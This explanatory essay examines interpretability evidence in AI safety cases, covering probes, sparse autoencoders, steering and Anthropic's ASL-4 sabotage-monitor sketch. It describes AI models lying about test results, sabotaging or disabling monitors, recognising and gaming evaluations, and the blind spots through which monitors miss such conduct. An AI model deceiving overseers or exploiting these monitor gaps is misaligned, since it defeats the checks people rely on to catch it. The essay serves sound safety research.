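# How much theoretical understanding safety cases should require of interpretability evidence

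## Safety cases, interpretability tools and what it means to understand a tool

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the practice has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. AI developers have become more interested in safety cases since 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies.

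AI developers have a kind of evidence that most of those industries never had. A language model is a computer program, and its developer can record every number it computes. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers mean. Interpretability evidence draws on them and not only on the model's outputs, and developers have begun to rely on it when they argue that a model is safe. The tools often work, but it is much less clear why they work or where they will stop working. Anyone who reviews such an argument therefore has to decide how well a tool must be understood before its readings can support part of a safety case.

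### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, scope, evidence and arguments. The objectives define "safe enough". In the paper's example, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The scope specifies the model, users and safeguards that the case covers. The evidence includes test results and expert reports, and the arguments explain why that evidence, if sound, shows that the system meets the objectives. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, so an open question counts against the developer.

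A hypothetical company wants an AI agent to write and test code on its servers, and it has to show that the agent will not lie to its operators about the results.

- *Claim:* in this job, the agent does not lie about whether its code passed the tests.
- *Evidence:* a probe, which is a simple classifier that turns the model's internal numbers into a score for deception, stayed below its alarm level on all 10,000 trial tasks.
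- *Warrant* (the reason why the evidence supports the claim): when the agent lies, the probe's score rises above the alarm level. In support, the company reports that the probe caught 90 of 100 known lies and flagged none of 1,000 honest answers.
- *Defeater* (a doubt that, if true, would undermine the claim or the step from evidence to claim): the known lies were short answers to trivia questions. A lie in the middle of a long coding task may look quite different inside the model.

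The evidence here is sound, because the probe really did not fire. All of the doubt concerns the warrant, and more trial tasks of the same kind would not remove it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a work on how to interpret the scores of machine learning models, treats validity as a property of the inference someone draws from a score, and holds that uncertainty in the warrants carries over to the conclusion. Validity is more commonly treated as a property of the tool. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, defines it as how well a tool measures what it is claimed to measure. For a safety case, it is more useful to examine the inference, because the same probe can support a sound conclusion about trivia and an unsound one about code.

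Small doubts about the parts of a safety case also compound. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied a method called Assurance 2.0 to a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. All seven components of the fragment had to hold, so 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). If one component relied on a probe whose warrant deserved only 80% confidence, that alone would keep the whole argument below 95%. Barrett and colleagues add that confidence might be higher if several different arguments supported the same claim. Interpretability evidence could supply one of those arguments.

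### Why developers want evidence from inside

Developers mostly judge a model by giving it tasks and watching what it does. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, and acknowledges that each has limitations.

A test can mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested, because the model may behave well only for the test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and it usually does not appear in the model's text. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, cites UK government tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 80% of the time and disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions.

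Safety tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed the results substantially, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one had opposite effects. A developer therefore cannot simply mark test results down by a fixed amount, because the error depends on what the model takes the test to be about. The output shows this only when the model happens to write it down. Developers hope to use interpretability tools to find it in the activations in the other cases.

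### The tools

A language model splits text into pieces, each a word or part of a word, and passes every piece through a stack of layers. At each layer, the piece has a list of numbers attached to it, often several thousand, called the model's activations. A developer can copy these numbers exactly, but none of them comes with a label such as "French" or "about to lie".

A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something a person can name, such as French text or an angry tone. Researchers usually look for features in the form of directions. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each activation. The sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, measures how strongly the pattern is present.

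To build a probe, researchers collect activations from labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers. They then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·a + b*, where *a* is the list of activations, is high for deceptive answers and low for honest ones. The fitting procedure will use anything that separates the two groups, so if the deceptive answers were also longer, the probe may detect length rather than deception.

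A sparse autoencoder needs no such labels. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them. Training minimises

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\|f\|_1,$$

where *â* is the activation as rebuilt from the dictionary, *f* lists how much of each feature went into it, and λ sets the price of using more. The first term penalises bad rebuilding and the second penalises long recipes. Afterwards people, or another model, look at the texts that trigger each feature and give it a name. Nothing in the formula refers to meaning. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that many different dictionaries can reach similar scores, so a good score does not show that a dictionary has found the concepts the model uses.

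Steering changes activations, whereas the other tools only read them. While the model runs, researchers add a multiple α of some direction *v* to the activations *a*, giving *a + αv*, and observe how the model's behaviour changes. A negative α suppresses the direction. If adding a "refusal" direction makes a model turn down harmless requests, the direction causally affects refusal to some extent, though it may affect other behaviours too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) surveys these tools and their unsolved problems.

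### Five grades of understanding

People who say they understand a tool can mean very different things. The five grades below are a working scale made up to compare cases; no regulator or standards body uses it.

1. *Measured performance.* Someone has tried the tool on cases with known answers and counted. A shopper who taps melons and then cuts them open may know that she picks a ripe one nine times in ten. She need have no idea why the sound changes.
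2. *Known limits.* The user also knows where the tool fails. A bathroom scale reads correctly on tiles and wrongly on carpet. Its owner keeps it on the tiles, and does not have to know what carpet does to the mechanism.
3. *Causal evidence.* Someone has changed the property and seen the reading follow, and has changed other things and seen it stay put. Ten litres of petrol move the needle of a fuel gauge, while a full boot and a hot day do not.
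4. *Explanatory theory.* An account of how the tool works predicts how it will perform where nobody has tried it. A pendulum of length *L* swings with period $2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$, where *g* is the strength of gravity. A clockmaker who has never left the coast can work out from this that her clock will lose about 40 seconds a day at an altitude of three kilometres.
5. *Proof.* A mathematical argument guarantees the tool's performance under stated assumptions. In the old ten-character book numbers (ISBNs), the characters multiplied by 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 must add up to a multiple of 11. One wrong character shifts the total by the product of two whole numbers between 1 and 10. Since 11 is prime, it divides no such product, so the check catches every single-character slip, including slips that no one has yet made.

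A higher grade does not always make a better tool. A fuel gauge can respond only to petrol and still be badly calibrated, and the ISBN check, despite its certainty, will accept the correct number of the wrong book. For the company's probe, measured performance is the 90 lies it caught out of 100. Known limits would be a list of the kinds of lie it misses. Causal evidence would come from pairs of tasks that differ in whether the agent lies and in as little else as possible. A theory would explain how models come to represent their own deceptions, well enough to predict whether the probe will work on next year's model. A proof would have to cover every task within the scope of the safety case.

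Interpretability papers most often overstate their findings when they move from measured performance to causal evidence. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. If certain activations predict when a model will refuse a request, a researcher may conclude that refusal is readable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will survive a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training). Steering helps test whether a direction affects the model's behaviour or only reflects it, as a fuel gauge's needle reflects the level in the tank but moving it adds no fuel.

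Joshi and colleagues also annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They attribute this to the field's young vocabulary, in which a verb like "encodes" can mean several things, and do not suggest that the findings are unreliable. The ambiguity still matters in a safety case, because a reviewer who takes "encodes deception" at face value has accepted an untested link between the evidence and the claim.

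### Four uses of a reading

How much understanding a tool needs depends a good deal on what its reading is for.

A safety case requires the least theoretical understanding of an interpretability tool when the tool only raises alarms. A monitor flags a conversation, and then a person or another model reads it. A false alarm wastes a few minutes, and a miss leaves the developer no worse off than before, provided that nobody relaxed the other checks because of the monitor. Sharkey and colleagues see value even in shallow readings for this purpose. Measured performance is often enough evidence, above all a low false-positive rate (the share of innocent cases that the tool flags by mistake), since people stop reading alarms that are nearly always wrong.

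Showing that a property is present requires more justification. An auditor who reports that a model has a hidden goal needs some reason to think that the tool's reading tracks the goal rather than a topic or tone that tends to accompany it. But the auditor can also use a positive finding to guide a search for other evidence in transcripts, training data or a new experiment. If that evidence confirms the finding, the safety case no longer depends on the tool alone.

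Absence claims get no such help, and a safety case mostly needs absence claims because it aims to show that something bad will not happen. If the company's agent had lied in ten of the 10,000 tasks, and the probe had an independent one-in-ten chance of missing each lie, the chance of it missing all ten would be one in ten billion. Its failure to flag any lies would then be very strong evidence that those ten lies did not happen. But if the lies were about code and the probe cannot detect lies about code, it would certainly miss all ten. The probe's record of catching 90 out of 100 trivia lies would be the same in both cases, and testing it on more trivia lies would not show whether its misses are independent or have a common cause.

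Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes a real instrument that failed in this way. It was meant to test whether a given direction in the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lay within the part of its activations that carries moral content, at the last position before the model begins its answer. As a check, Reblitz-Richardson ran the test on directions already known to be moral. They scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the benchmark of 0.557, which is the level that 95% of random directions fall below. A low score at that position was therefore not evidence that a direction lacked moral content. The test failed because the activations there vary in only about fifteen effective dimensions, too few for it to tell directions apart.

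The instrument returned an ordinary-looking number with no error message. A positive control, which is a trial on cases where the property is certainly present, exposed the fault. Positive controls need ground truth, meaning an independent and trusted answer to check against, and this is easier to get for moral language than for a hidden goal in a newly trained model. Feakins and colleagues object more broadly to AI safety cases that call a system safe because the developer found nothing wrong with it at release, whereas aerospace engineers would point to decisions made throughout its design. The same objection applies to using a probe that detected nothing in a finished model as evidence of safety.

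Lastly, a reading can check whether another test is valid. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes how the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0% when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This gave Anthropic a reason to stop relying on the 0%, though it didn't directly show how safe the model was. The 8% is also hard to interpret, because a steering direction can mix several concepts. If this one also carried something like ordinary caution, removing it would produce misbehaviour that the model would not show in real use.

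### Is a good record enough?

One view is that success on realistic tests is enough, even without a theory of why a tool works. Nanda and colleagues, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argue that researchers fool themselves easily and that objective tasks with measurable results are the best protection. They cite their own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They tracked progress by how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but nobody knew how that measure related to usefulness. They also had a plausible theoretical reason to expect a classifier built from interpretable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, and they learned only by testing that it mostly did not. Meanwhile, useful work such as the Sonnet 4.5 audit went ahead with a very incomplete understanding of the model. Their essay is about how to choose research, but its argument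 extends naturally to safety cases. If a tool keeps giving right answers on realistic tasks, requiring a theory of how it works could exclude good evidence and leave the developer relying on behavioural tests that are worse.

The opposing view is that, without theory, a tool's track record is evidence only about the cases it includes. Joshi and colleagues list successes that did not generalize: edits to a model's knowledge that failed when someone rephrased the question, steering directions that failed outside the data they came from, and probes that failed when the inputs changed. This may not matter much for exploration, but they argue that safety-critical use requires asking "why something works, and when it will stop working". Success on a test task is informative about the real task only if it rules out explanations under which the tool would pass the test but fail the real task, and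 a success rate alone cannot show that it does. They want researchers to state the assumptions under which a result should carry over, so that someone can check them before deployment, but they do not ask for a complete theory of the model.

Both camps cite the poor performance of sparse-autoencoder classifiers on unfamiliar data. Nanda and colleagues take it as a reason to trust tests over expectations, while Joshi and colleagues take it as an example of what happens when the training data leave open which features should generalise. The disagreement matters most when a developer releases a new model. Someone who relies on a tool's track record can reply that the developer should test the tool again, which is a good reply where known cases exist. For a property like a hidden goal, the known cases usually come from model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained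 to have the flaw. The tool's score on model organisms cannot show whether a deliberately trained flaw looks the same inside the model as one that arose by accident.

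## Anthropic's 2024 sketch of a safety case and the sparse autoencoders it relied on

Anthropic included interpretability in its safety plans before its tools were good enough for the role. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sorts models into AI Safety Levels and attaches precautions to each. ASL-4 covers models that might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by acting on their own. Anthropic had not yet written the precautions for that level. It warned that they might depend on unsolved research problems, such as using interpretability "to demonstrate mechanistically that a model is unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviors". In its early notes on ASL-4, Anthropic also called for enough progress in interpretability, alignment training and evaluation to support an "affirmative case" that a model would not try to undermine the company's safety measures.

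The word "mechanistically" sets a high standard. A good record of alarms would not meet it, because a record does not describe a mechanism. Anthropic was asking for causal evidence at least, and probably for some theory. The word "unlikely" is softer, which suggests Anthropic did not expect a proof.

In November 2024, Roger Grosse published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024) on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. It presents three hypothetical arguments that a safety case might contain, one of which rests on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal workings. Grosse points out that the simplest argument for a model's safety is that it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, and that developers will need a different argument once this stops being true. The sketches address the risk of sabotage, in which a capable model deliberately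 works against its developer, for example by corrupting safety tests or disabling the systems that monitor it. Grosse did not present the sketches as company policy, and wrote that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

### The argument, step by step

The sketch's central claim is that the model cannot sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without triggering a monitor and a detailed human review of the session. This is a conditional absence claim, because it rules out such actions only when they go undetected. The model may still be able to sabotage things, and may even want to.

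1. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, or something similar, on the model's activations and work out what its features represent. They look especially at features that become active when they instruct the model to misbehave, or push its activations in that direction.
2. They pick out "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan. A second group, of medium concern, contains features like deception that are harmless in some settings and alarming in others.
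3. A monitor watches these features while people use the model. If the high-concern features activate more than a handful of times, Anthropic withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.
4. Researchers also steer features to find out whether the model behaves differently when it believes that it is being tested.
5. They check the whole method on model organisms. In some, they switch off a suspicious feature and see whether the sabotage stops. They also play games in which a red team builds a misaligned model and tries to get it past the monitor.
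6. Nobody trains the model against the monitored features. If training punished the model whenever a "harmful plan" feature appeared, the model could learn to plan harm in some way that did not activate the feature, and the alarm would go quiet without the model becoming any safer.

Step 3 requires a very low false-positive rate. Suppose the model handles ten million sessions and "a handful" means five. Harmless sessions can then trigger the alarm at most once in two million. A trial with no false alarms in 1,000 harmless sessions would be far too small to show this, since a monitor with a true rate of three in 1,000 would pass it about one time in twenty and then raise 30,000 false alarms over the ten million sessions. But developers have plenty of harmless sessions, so they can measure the rate by counting false alarms, without knowing why the monitor doesn't trigger on the rest.

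Step 5 is harder to interpret. A reader commenting on *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, the LessWrong post that announced the sketches, asked how switching off features could justify such a strong claim. If a model organism stops its sabotage when researchers remove a feature, the feature was necessary for the sabotage in that model and those trials. But a different combination of features, or a mechanism that no feature describes well, might produce sabotage in the next model. The reader expected the evidence to weaken as models improved, because more capable models would have more ways to cause harm.

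The number of model organisms matters too. Grosse's sketch has three, and another commenter guessed that even after three successes there was about a one-in-three chance that the monitor would fail completely in real use. By a standard calculation, a method that fails on a share *p* of misaligned models passes three random ones with probability (1 − *p*)³. That is still 5% when *p* is 63%, so three successes cannot rule out with 95% confidence that the method fails more often than it works. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% would take about 300 successes in a row. The calculation also assumes that the model organisms are a random sample of the misaligned models that developers will meet, and nobody has a way to ensure that.

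Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill raised a more basic problem, which is how anyone would find the high-concern features to begin with. A sparse autoencoder learns features from activations that actually occur. But if a feature for carrying out a harmful plan occurred in normal use, Anthropic would already have withdrawn the model. Goldowsky-Dill, in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, therefore looked for places outside normal use where researchers might learn it:

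- in the base model, before safety training
- in transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model reads but did not write
- in a model that researchers have prompted to misbehave
- in a model whose activations they have perturbed

The medium-concern features are easier to find. A model lies harmlessly when it plays a shady car salesman or the party game Mafia, and a deception feature learned there might also activate when the model vouches for code that contains a back door. All of these plans assume that a feature learned in one setting will work in another. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could probably gather enough evidence to consider this likely, but not enough to be highly confident. A reply, apparently from Grosse, agreed that finding such features was an open problem and suggested that a rule might combine several features and raise the alarm when the model intends a harmful plan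 and is not attributing the thought to a fictional character.

### Which assumptions need a theory

Some of the assumptions behind the central claim are explicit in the sketch, and its readers pointed out others. These assumptions need very different kinds of support.

| Assumption | What would support it | Lowest grade that would do |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless sessions almost never trigger the monitor | Counting alarms in ordinary use | Measured performance |
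| Reviewers recognise sabotage in a flagged session and act in time | Planted cases and drills | Measured performance |
| Nobody trained the model against the monitored features | The developer's training records | None, since this concerns the developer's conduct |
| The model cannot disguise its own activations | Attempts to make it do so, repeated for each new model | Known limits |
| Sabotage in model organisms depends on the monitored features | Switching those features off, and others for comparison | Causal evidence |
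| The same holds for a model that became misaligned by accident | An account of how training produces such a model | Explanatory theory |
| The dictionary covers every route to sabotage | An account of what dictionaries leave out | Explanatory theory |

A record of test results could help support the fourth assumption. Grosse considers it implausible that a model could work out how to manipulate its own activations without a training signal to guide it, though he notes that a real safety case would have to justify this and that he has no clear picture of how. A commenter proposed asking Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping its internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge as inactive as possible, measuring how well it does, and checking whether larger models do better. Consistent failure would be decent evidence about the models tested and some evidence about the next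 one. The developer would not need a theory of introspection, as long as it repeated the test and capabilities did not jump from one model to the next.

The central claim depends mostly on the last two assumptions, which a record cannot support at present because the relevant cases do not exist. The sketch needs theory here mainly as a substitute for those cases. If developers had caught several hundred models that became saboteurs by accident, they could try the monitor on those and do without the theory. Goldowsky-Dill mentions the option of catching and studying the first model that schemes against its developer, but calls this a risky game.

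### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

Whether the dictionary is likely to cover the routes to sabotage depends on how it is made. A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation *a* into a list of feature strengths *f*, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation *â*:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

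ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices *W* and the constants *b* start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss $\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\|f\|_1$, where λ sets the weight of the penalty on feature activations.

Each column of the decoder matrix is one feature's direction, and training usually fixes its length at one so that the network cannot avoid the sparsity penalty by using tiny strengths and large directions. The list *f* is much longer than *a*, but most of its entries are zero for any given piece of text. Other versions control the number of active features differently. The TopK version that *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies to networks trained on neural recordings keeps only the *k* strongest features and drops the penalty.

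A small calculation shows which features this loss favours. Suppose that a pattern of strength *s* appears in the activations, and that one dictionary entry points exactly along it. The best feature strength is the one that minimises (*s* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is *f* = *s* − λ/2 if *s* is larger than λ/2 and zero if it is not. The autoencoder therefore ignores weak patterns entirely. For stronger ones, having the entry lowers the loss by (*s* − λ/2)² each time the pattern appears. If the pattern appears in a share *p* of the training text, the average benefit is

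$$p\,(s-\lambda/2)^2.$$

The dictionary has a limited number of entries, so training tends to fill them with patterns for which frequency times strength is large. A pattern that appears in one passage in a thousand counts a thousand times as much as an equally strong pattern that appears in one in a million. High-concern features are rare by definition, so a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text gains very little by learning them. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), who built autoencoders specifically for safety research, also describe safety as a domain of low-frequency concepts and treat choosing a suitable autoencoder as a separate problem.

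The sparsity penalty can also distort features that the dictionary does contain. Let *u* be a direction for lying and let *v*, at right angles to it, mark lies about test results. When a coding agent lies about a test, its activations contain *u* + *v*. A dictionary with the entries *u* and *v* can rebuild this exactly by using each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with the entries *u* and (*u* + *v*)/√2 can also rebuild it exactly, using only the second entry at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries handle all other lies equally well, so training favors the second. But in the second dictionary, the entry *u* stays at zero whenever the agent lies about a test. Someone who reads the texts that activate *u* will find only lies and will reasonably name the feature "lying". A monitor that watches this feature will then miss the agent's lies about tests,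 which are the lies its developer most wants to catch.

Researchers call this "feature absorption." Google DeepMind's interpretability team lists it among the known flaws of sparse autoencoders and notes that a newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, has reduced it substantially.

### Why researchers trusted readable features

Sparse autoencoders became popular because they seemed to solve the problem that most individual neurons in a language model respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation for this is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), writes that the problem blocked progress for a while, until Anthropic and others found that sparse autoencoders could recover combinations with much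 clearer meanings, called features. He gives examples such as "genres of music that express discontent" and says that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Because nobody had told the autoencoder to look for these concepts, it seemed natural to conclude that the model itself used them.

Anthropic also had causal evidence for some features. When its researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge, even in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the feature's direction influences what the model writes about.

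People cannot interpret millions of features by hand, so researchers have another language model do it. They give it texts that activate a feature strongly, weakly and not at all, and it writes a short description of the feature. A model then uses the description to predict how strongly new texts will activate the feature. The correlation between the predicted and measured activations is the feature's interpretability score.

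These scores can mislead even when every step works. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme hypothetical case in which a small group of unreadable features does all the reconstruction, while a vast number of others each detect one particular pair of words. The average score would be excellent because almost every feature would be perfectly readable, but the readable features would reveal almost nothing about the model. They recommend weighting each feature by how often it activates, which removes this particular problem.

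A second weakness matters more for the sketch because its central claim is about sensitivity, the share of relevant texts that activate a feature. People usually judge a feature by whether the texts that activate it share a theme. This checks for false positives, but it doesn't show how many other texts with that theme fail to activate the feature. Smith and colleagues cite poor sensitivity as one reason they doubt that sparse autoencoders will transform the field.

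### Tests against simpler methods

By early 2025 several groups wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders could do anything useful that simpler methods could not. The DeepMind team tested them on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a task close to what a safety monitor does. They used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model.

The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful ones from the HarmBench collection and harmless ones from the Alpaca collection. The researchers disguised some of the harmful prompts with jailbreaks. They also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as ones that asked the model just to count the words in a dangerous request. A separate set of 3,850 prompts came from other collections and used jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training. A method that had learned the quirks of the training set should do worse on these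 new prompts than one that had learned to recognise harmful intent.

The team compared an ordinary linear probe, which may use all the activations, with probes limited to a few sparse autoencoder features. The ordinary probe did better on unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected the reverse, reasoning that a probe built from a few meaningful concepts would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. The ordinary probe's AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher reading than a random harmless one, was 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training set. Probes using about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. When Smith and colleagues trained the autoencoders further on chat data, the results improved but closed only about half the gap.

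They then tested how much the information lost by the autoencoder matters, by training an ordinary probe on the rebuilt activations *â* instead of the originals *a*. This lowered the score by a negligible 0.0018 on familiar prompts. On unfamiliar prompts it lowered the score by 0.048, raising the error rate from about one pair in a thousand to about one in twenty. A developer who validated a monitor only on familiar cases would not have noticed the larger drop.

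It's hard to draw general conclusions about sparse autoencoders, as the team admits. They suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of basic concepts, that the dictionaries may lack the necessary directions, or that the dictionaries may represent accidental patterns as neatly as real ones, and they suspect a mixture of these. The task also concerned a user's intentions, which are present in the text of the prompt, whereas the sketch concerns the model's intentions. Nobody knows which task is harder, but a person can at least check the labels for the first.

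In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of probe on a wide range of datasets, under conditions where they expected the autoencoders to have an advantage: little training data, few positive examples, wrong labels, or a shift between training and test data. In practice, a researcher can choose among several methods for each dataset, so they also tested whether adding sparse autoencoders to the available methods improved the results. It occasionally did on individual datasets, but they could not design a combination that consistently beat one made of simpler methods alone.

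*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how easily the same researchers could have reported a success. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to do better, and promising results repeatedly misled them at first, but the advantage disappeared each time they worked harder on the simpler method. Many earlier successes had compared autoencoders with weaker alternatives or had studied a single example in detail.

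Both groups did find the autoencoders good at exposing faults in data. The DeepMind team noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts just detected question marks, which worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team cleaned the data before running the comparison, so the ordinary probe benefited from what the autoencoder had revealed. Kantamneni and colleagues could also find such faults with simpler methods.

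These results weaken the case for sparse autoencoders more than they weaken the structure of the sketch. Grosse wrote "sparse autoencoders or similar techniques", and a developer could use a linear probe instead without changing the other steps. The DeepMind results suggest that a probe would be a better monitor for anything the developer can label. But the developer would lose the main attraction of sparse autoencoders, which is that they might reveal a dangerous feature nobody had thought to look for. This matters because the sketch needs to cover every route to sabotage, and a probe finds only what its labelled examples contain.

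### Random networks and known answers

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity when they left out the proper statistical correction. The salmon was a negative control, a case where there is certainly nothing to detect. The equivalent in interpretability is a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing and so has no concepts to find.

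Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that they got similar automated interpretability scores to autoencoders trained on the activations of trained transformers (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). If an autoencoder can get similar scores on a network that has learned nothing, the scores cannot be evidence that it has found what a trained network has learned.

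A plausible explanation is that the readable structure comes from the text. Even a random network turns the words "bridge" and "salmon" into different numbers and passes those differences from layer to layer. A sparse autoencoder can pick them out and produce a feature that a reader will recognize as "bridge". That feature is real, but it describes the input rather than what the network does with it. Some features in a trained model may still reflect its computation, and the Golden Gate experiment is still evidence that one direction affects the output. But the result means that readability is not a reason to believe that a dictionary reveals how the model computes its output.

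*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the opposite control, a test on artificial data built from known features. Three out of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, which is the measure that training improves. Recovery may be better or worse on real activations. Amodei's rough estimate for a real model also suggests that most features are missed. He believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, of which the 30 million that Anthropic found would be about 3%.

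A dictionary with coverage this low can still be useful for exploration, since a researcher can learn a great deal from 30 million features. But the absence of a sabotage feature from the dictionary does not show that the model has no representation of sabotage, unless there is some reason to think that the missing features are unimportant. The formula for the average benefit of a feature gives some reason to fear that the missing features are the rare ones.

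Even when a dictionary scores well, other dictionaries may score just as well, which is the difficulty Joshi and colleagues raised. Heap and colleagues cite a 2025 paper titled *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when no amount of the available kind of data can determine it.

Explanations of behaviour can have the same problem. Suppose a coding agent has always reported its failed tests. It might be honest, or it might report failures only when it expects someone to verify its report. If someone verified every report in the data, both explanations fit perfectly. More such data would not distinguish them, but an experiment that varied the chance of verification might. Looking inside the model helps only if the method used can distinguish them, and a method that supports several different accounts of the same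 computation may be unable to.

Non-identifiability is less of a problem when a feature is used as an alarm. If the feature activates during sabotage and rarely otherwise, a developer can use it even if a different dictionary would have divided the concepts differently. Non-identifiability is more of a problem for a claim that a feature is absent, because a feature missing from one dictionary may be present in another that fits equally well.

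### Replies and improved methods

By 2026 defenders of sparse autoencoders had narrowed their claims. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) accept that the method may be less effective for acting on known concepts, which is what most of the negative results tested. They argue that it is especially good at discovering concepts nobody had specified in advance, and that this distinction explains why some studies succeed and others fail. The question-mark feature fits their account well, since the DeepMind team had not been looking for punctuation.

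If they are right, sparse autoencoders are best suited to producing leads for an auditor to confirm by other means, a use that needs little theory. But the sketch requires the monitor to detect every route to sabotage, and even the best available tool for discovering unknown concepts could miss many of them.

Others have tried to build better dictionaries for safety work. *Safe-SAIL* (2025), an earlier version of the work by Weng and colleagues, many of them at Alibaba, includes a set of autoencoders with explanations for 1,758 safety-related features in four domains: pornography, politics, violence and terror. The researchers selected the autoencoders for how well they pick up safety-related features, which directly addresses the problem of rare concepts. The four domains are all topics of text, and a person can check whether a passage is about violence by reading it, but no comparable set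 of trusted labels exists for a model's private intention to deceive its developer.

### What silence from the monitor is worth

Amodei's essay appeared in 2025, shortly after the DeepMind team published its results and decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders, but he was more hopeful. He wanted a "brain scan" for AI models with a high chance of revealing tendencies to lie, seek power or give in to jailbreaks, and he expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests models at ASL-4. The company's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei would bet strongly on having a sophisticated and reliable scan within five to ten years, though he worried that very powerful models would arrive first. His evidence included an exercise in which a red team hid a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of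 interpretability tools.

Neel Nanda, who worked on both the DeepMind study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues, argued in May 2025 against the view, which he once held, that interpretability offers a reliable way to find deceptive models. The reasoning behind that view is that a deceptive model can write whatever its developers want to read, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. Nanda agrees that outputs are unreliable evidence, but objects that people who make this argument hold interpretability to a lower standard. Interpretability tools also make errors, and there is no ground truth to measure progress against. A model may contain a clean, understandable core and a long tail of odd special cases, and nobody can be sure that deception belongs to the core. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations in ways that the tools cannot read.

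Nanda's point about negative results is the most relevant to the sketch. Finding a mechanism for deception would be informative, but failing to find one could mean either that none exists or that the search missed it. He asks whether someone would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before that failure became meaningful evidence that none exists, and thinks the necessary level is far beyond current methods.

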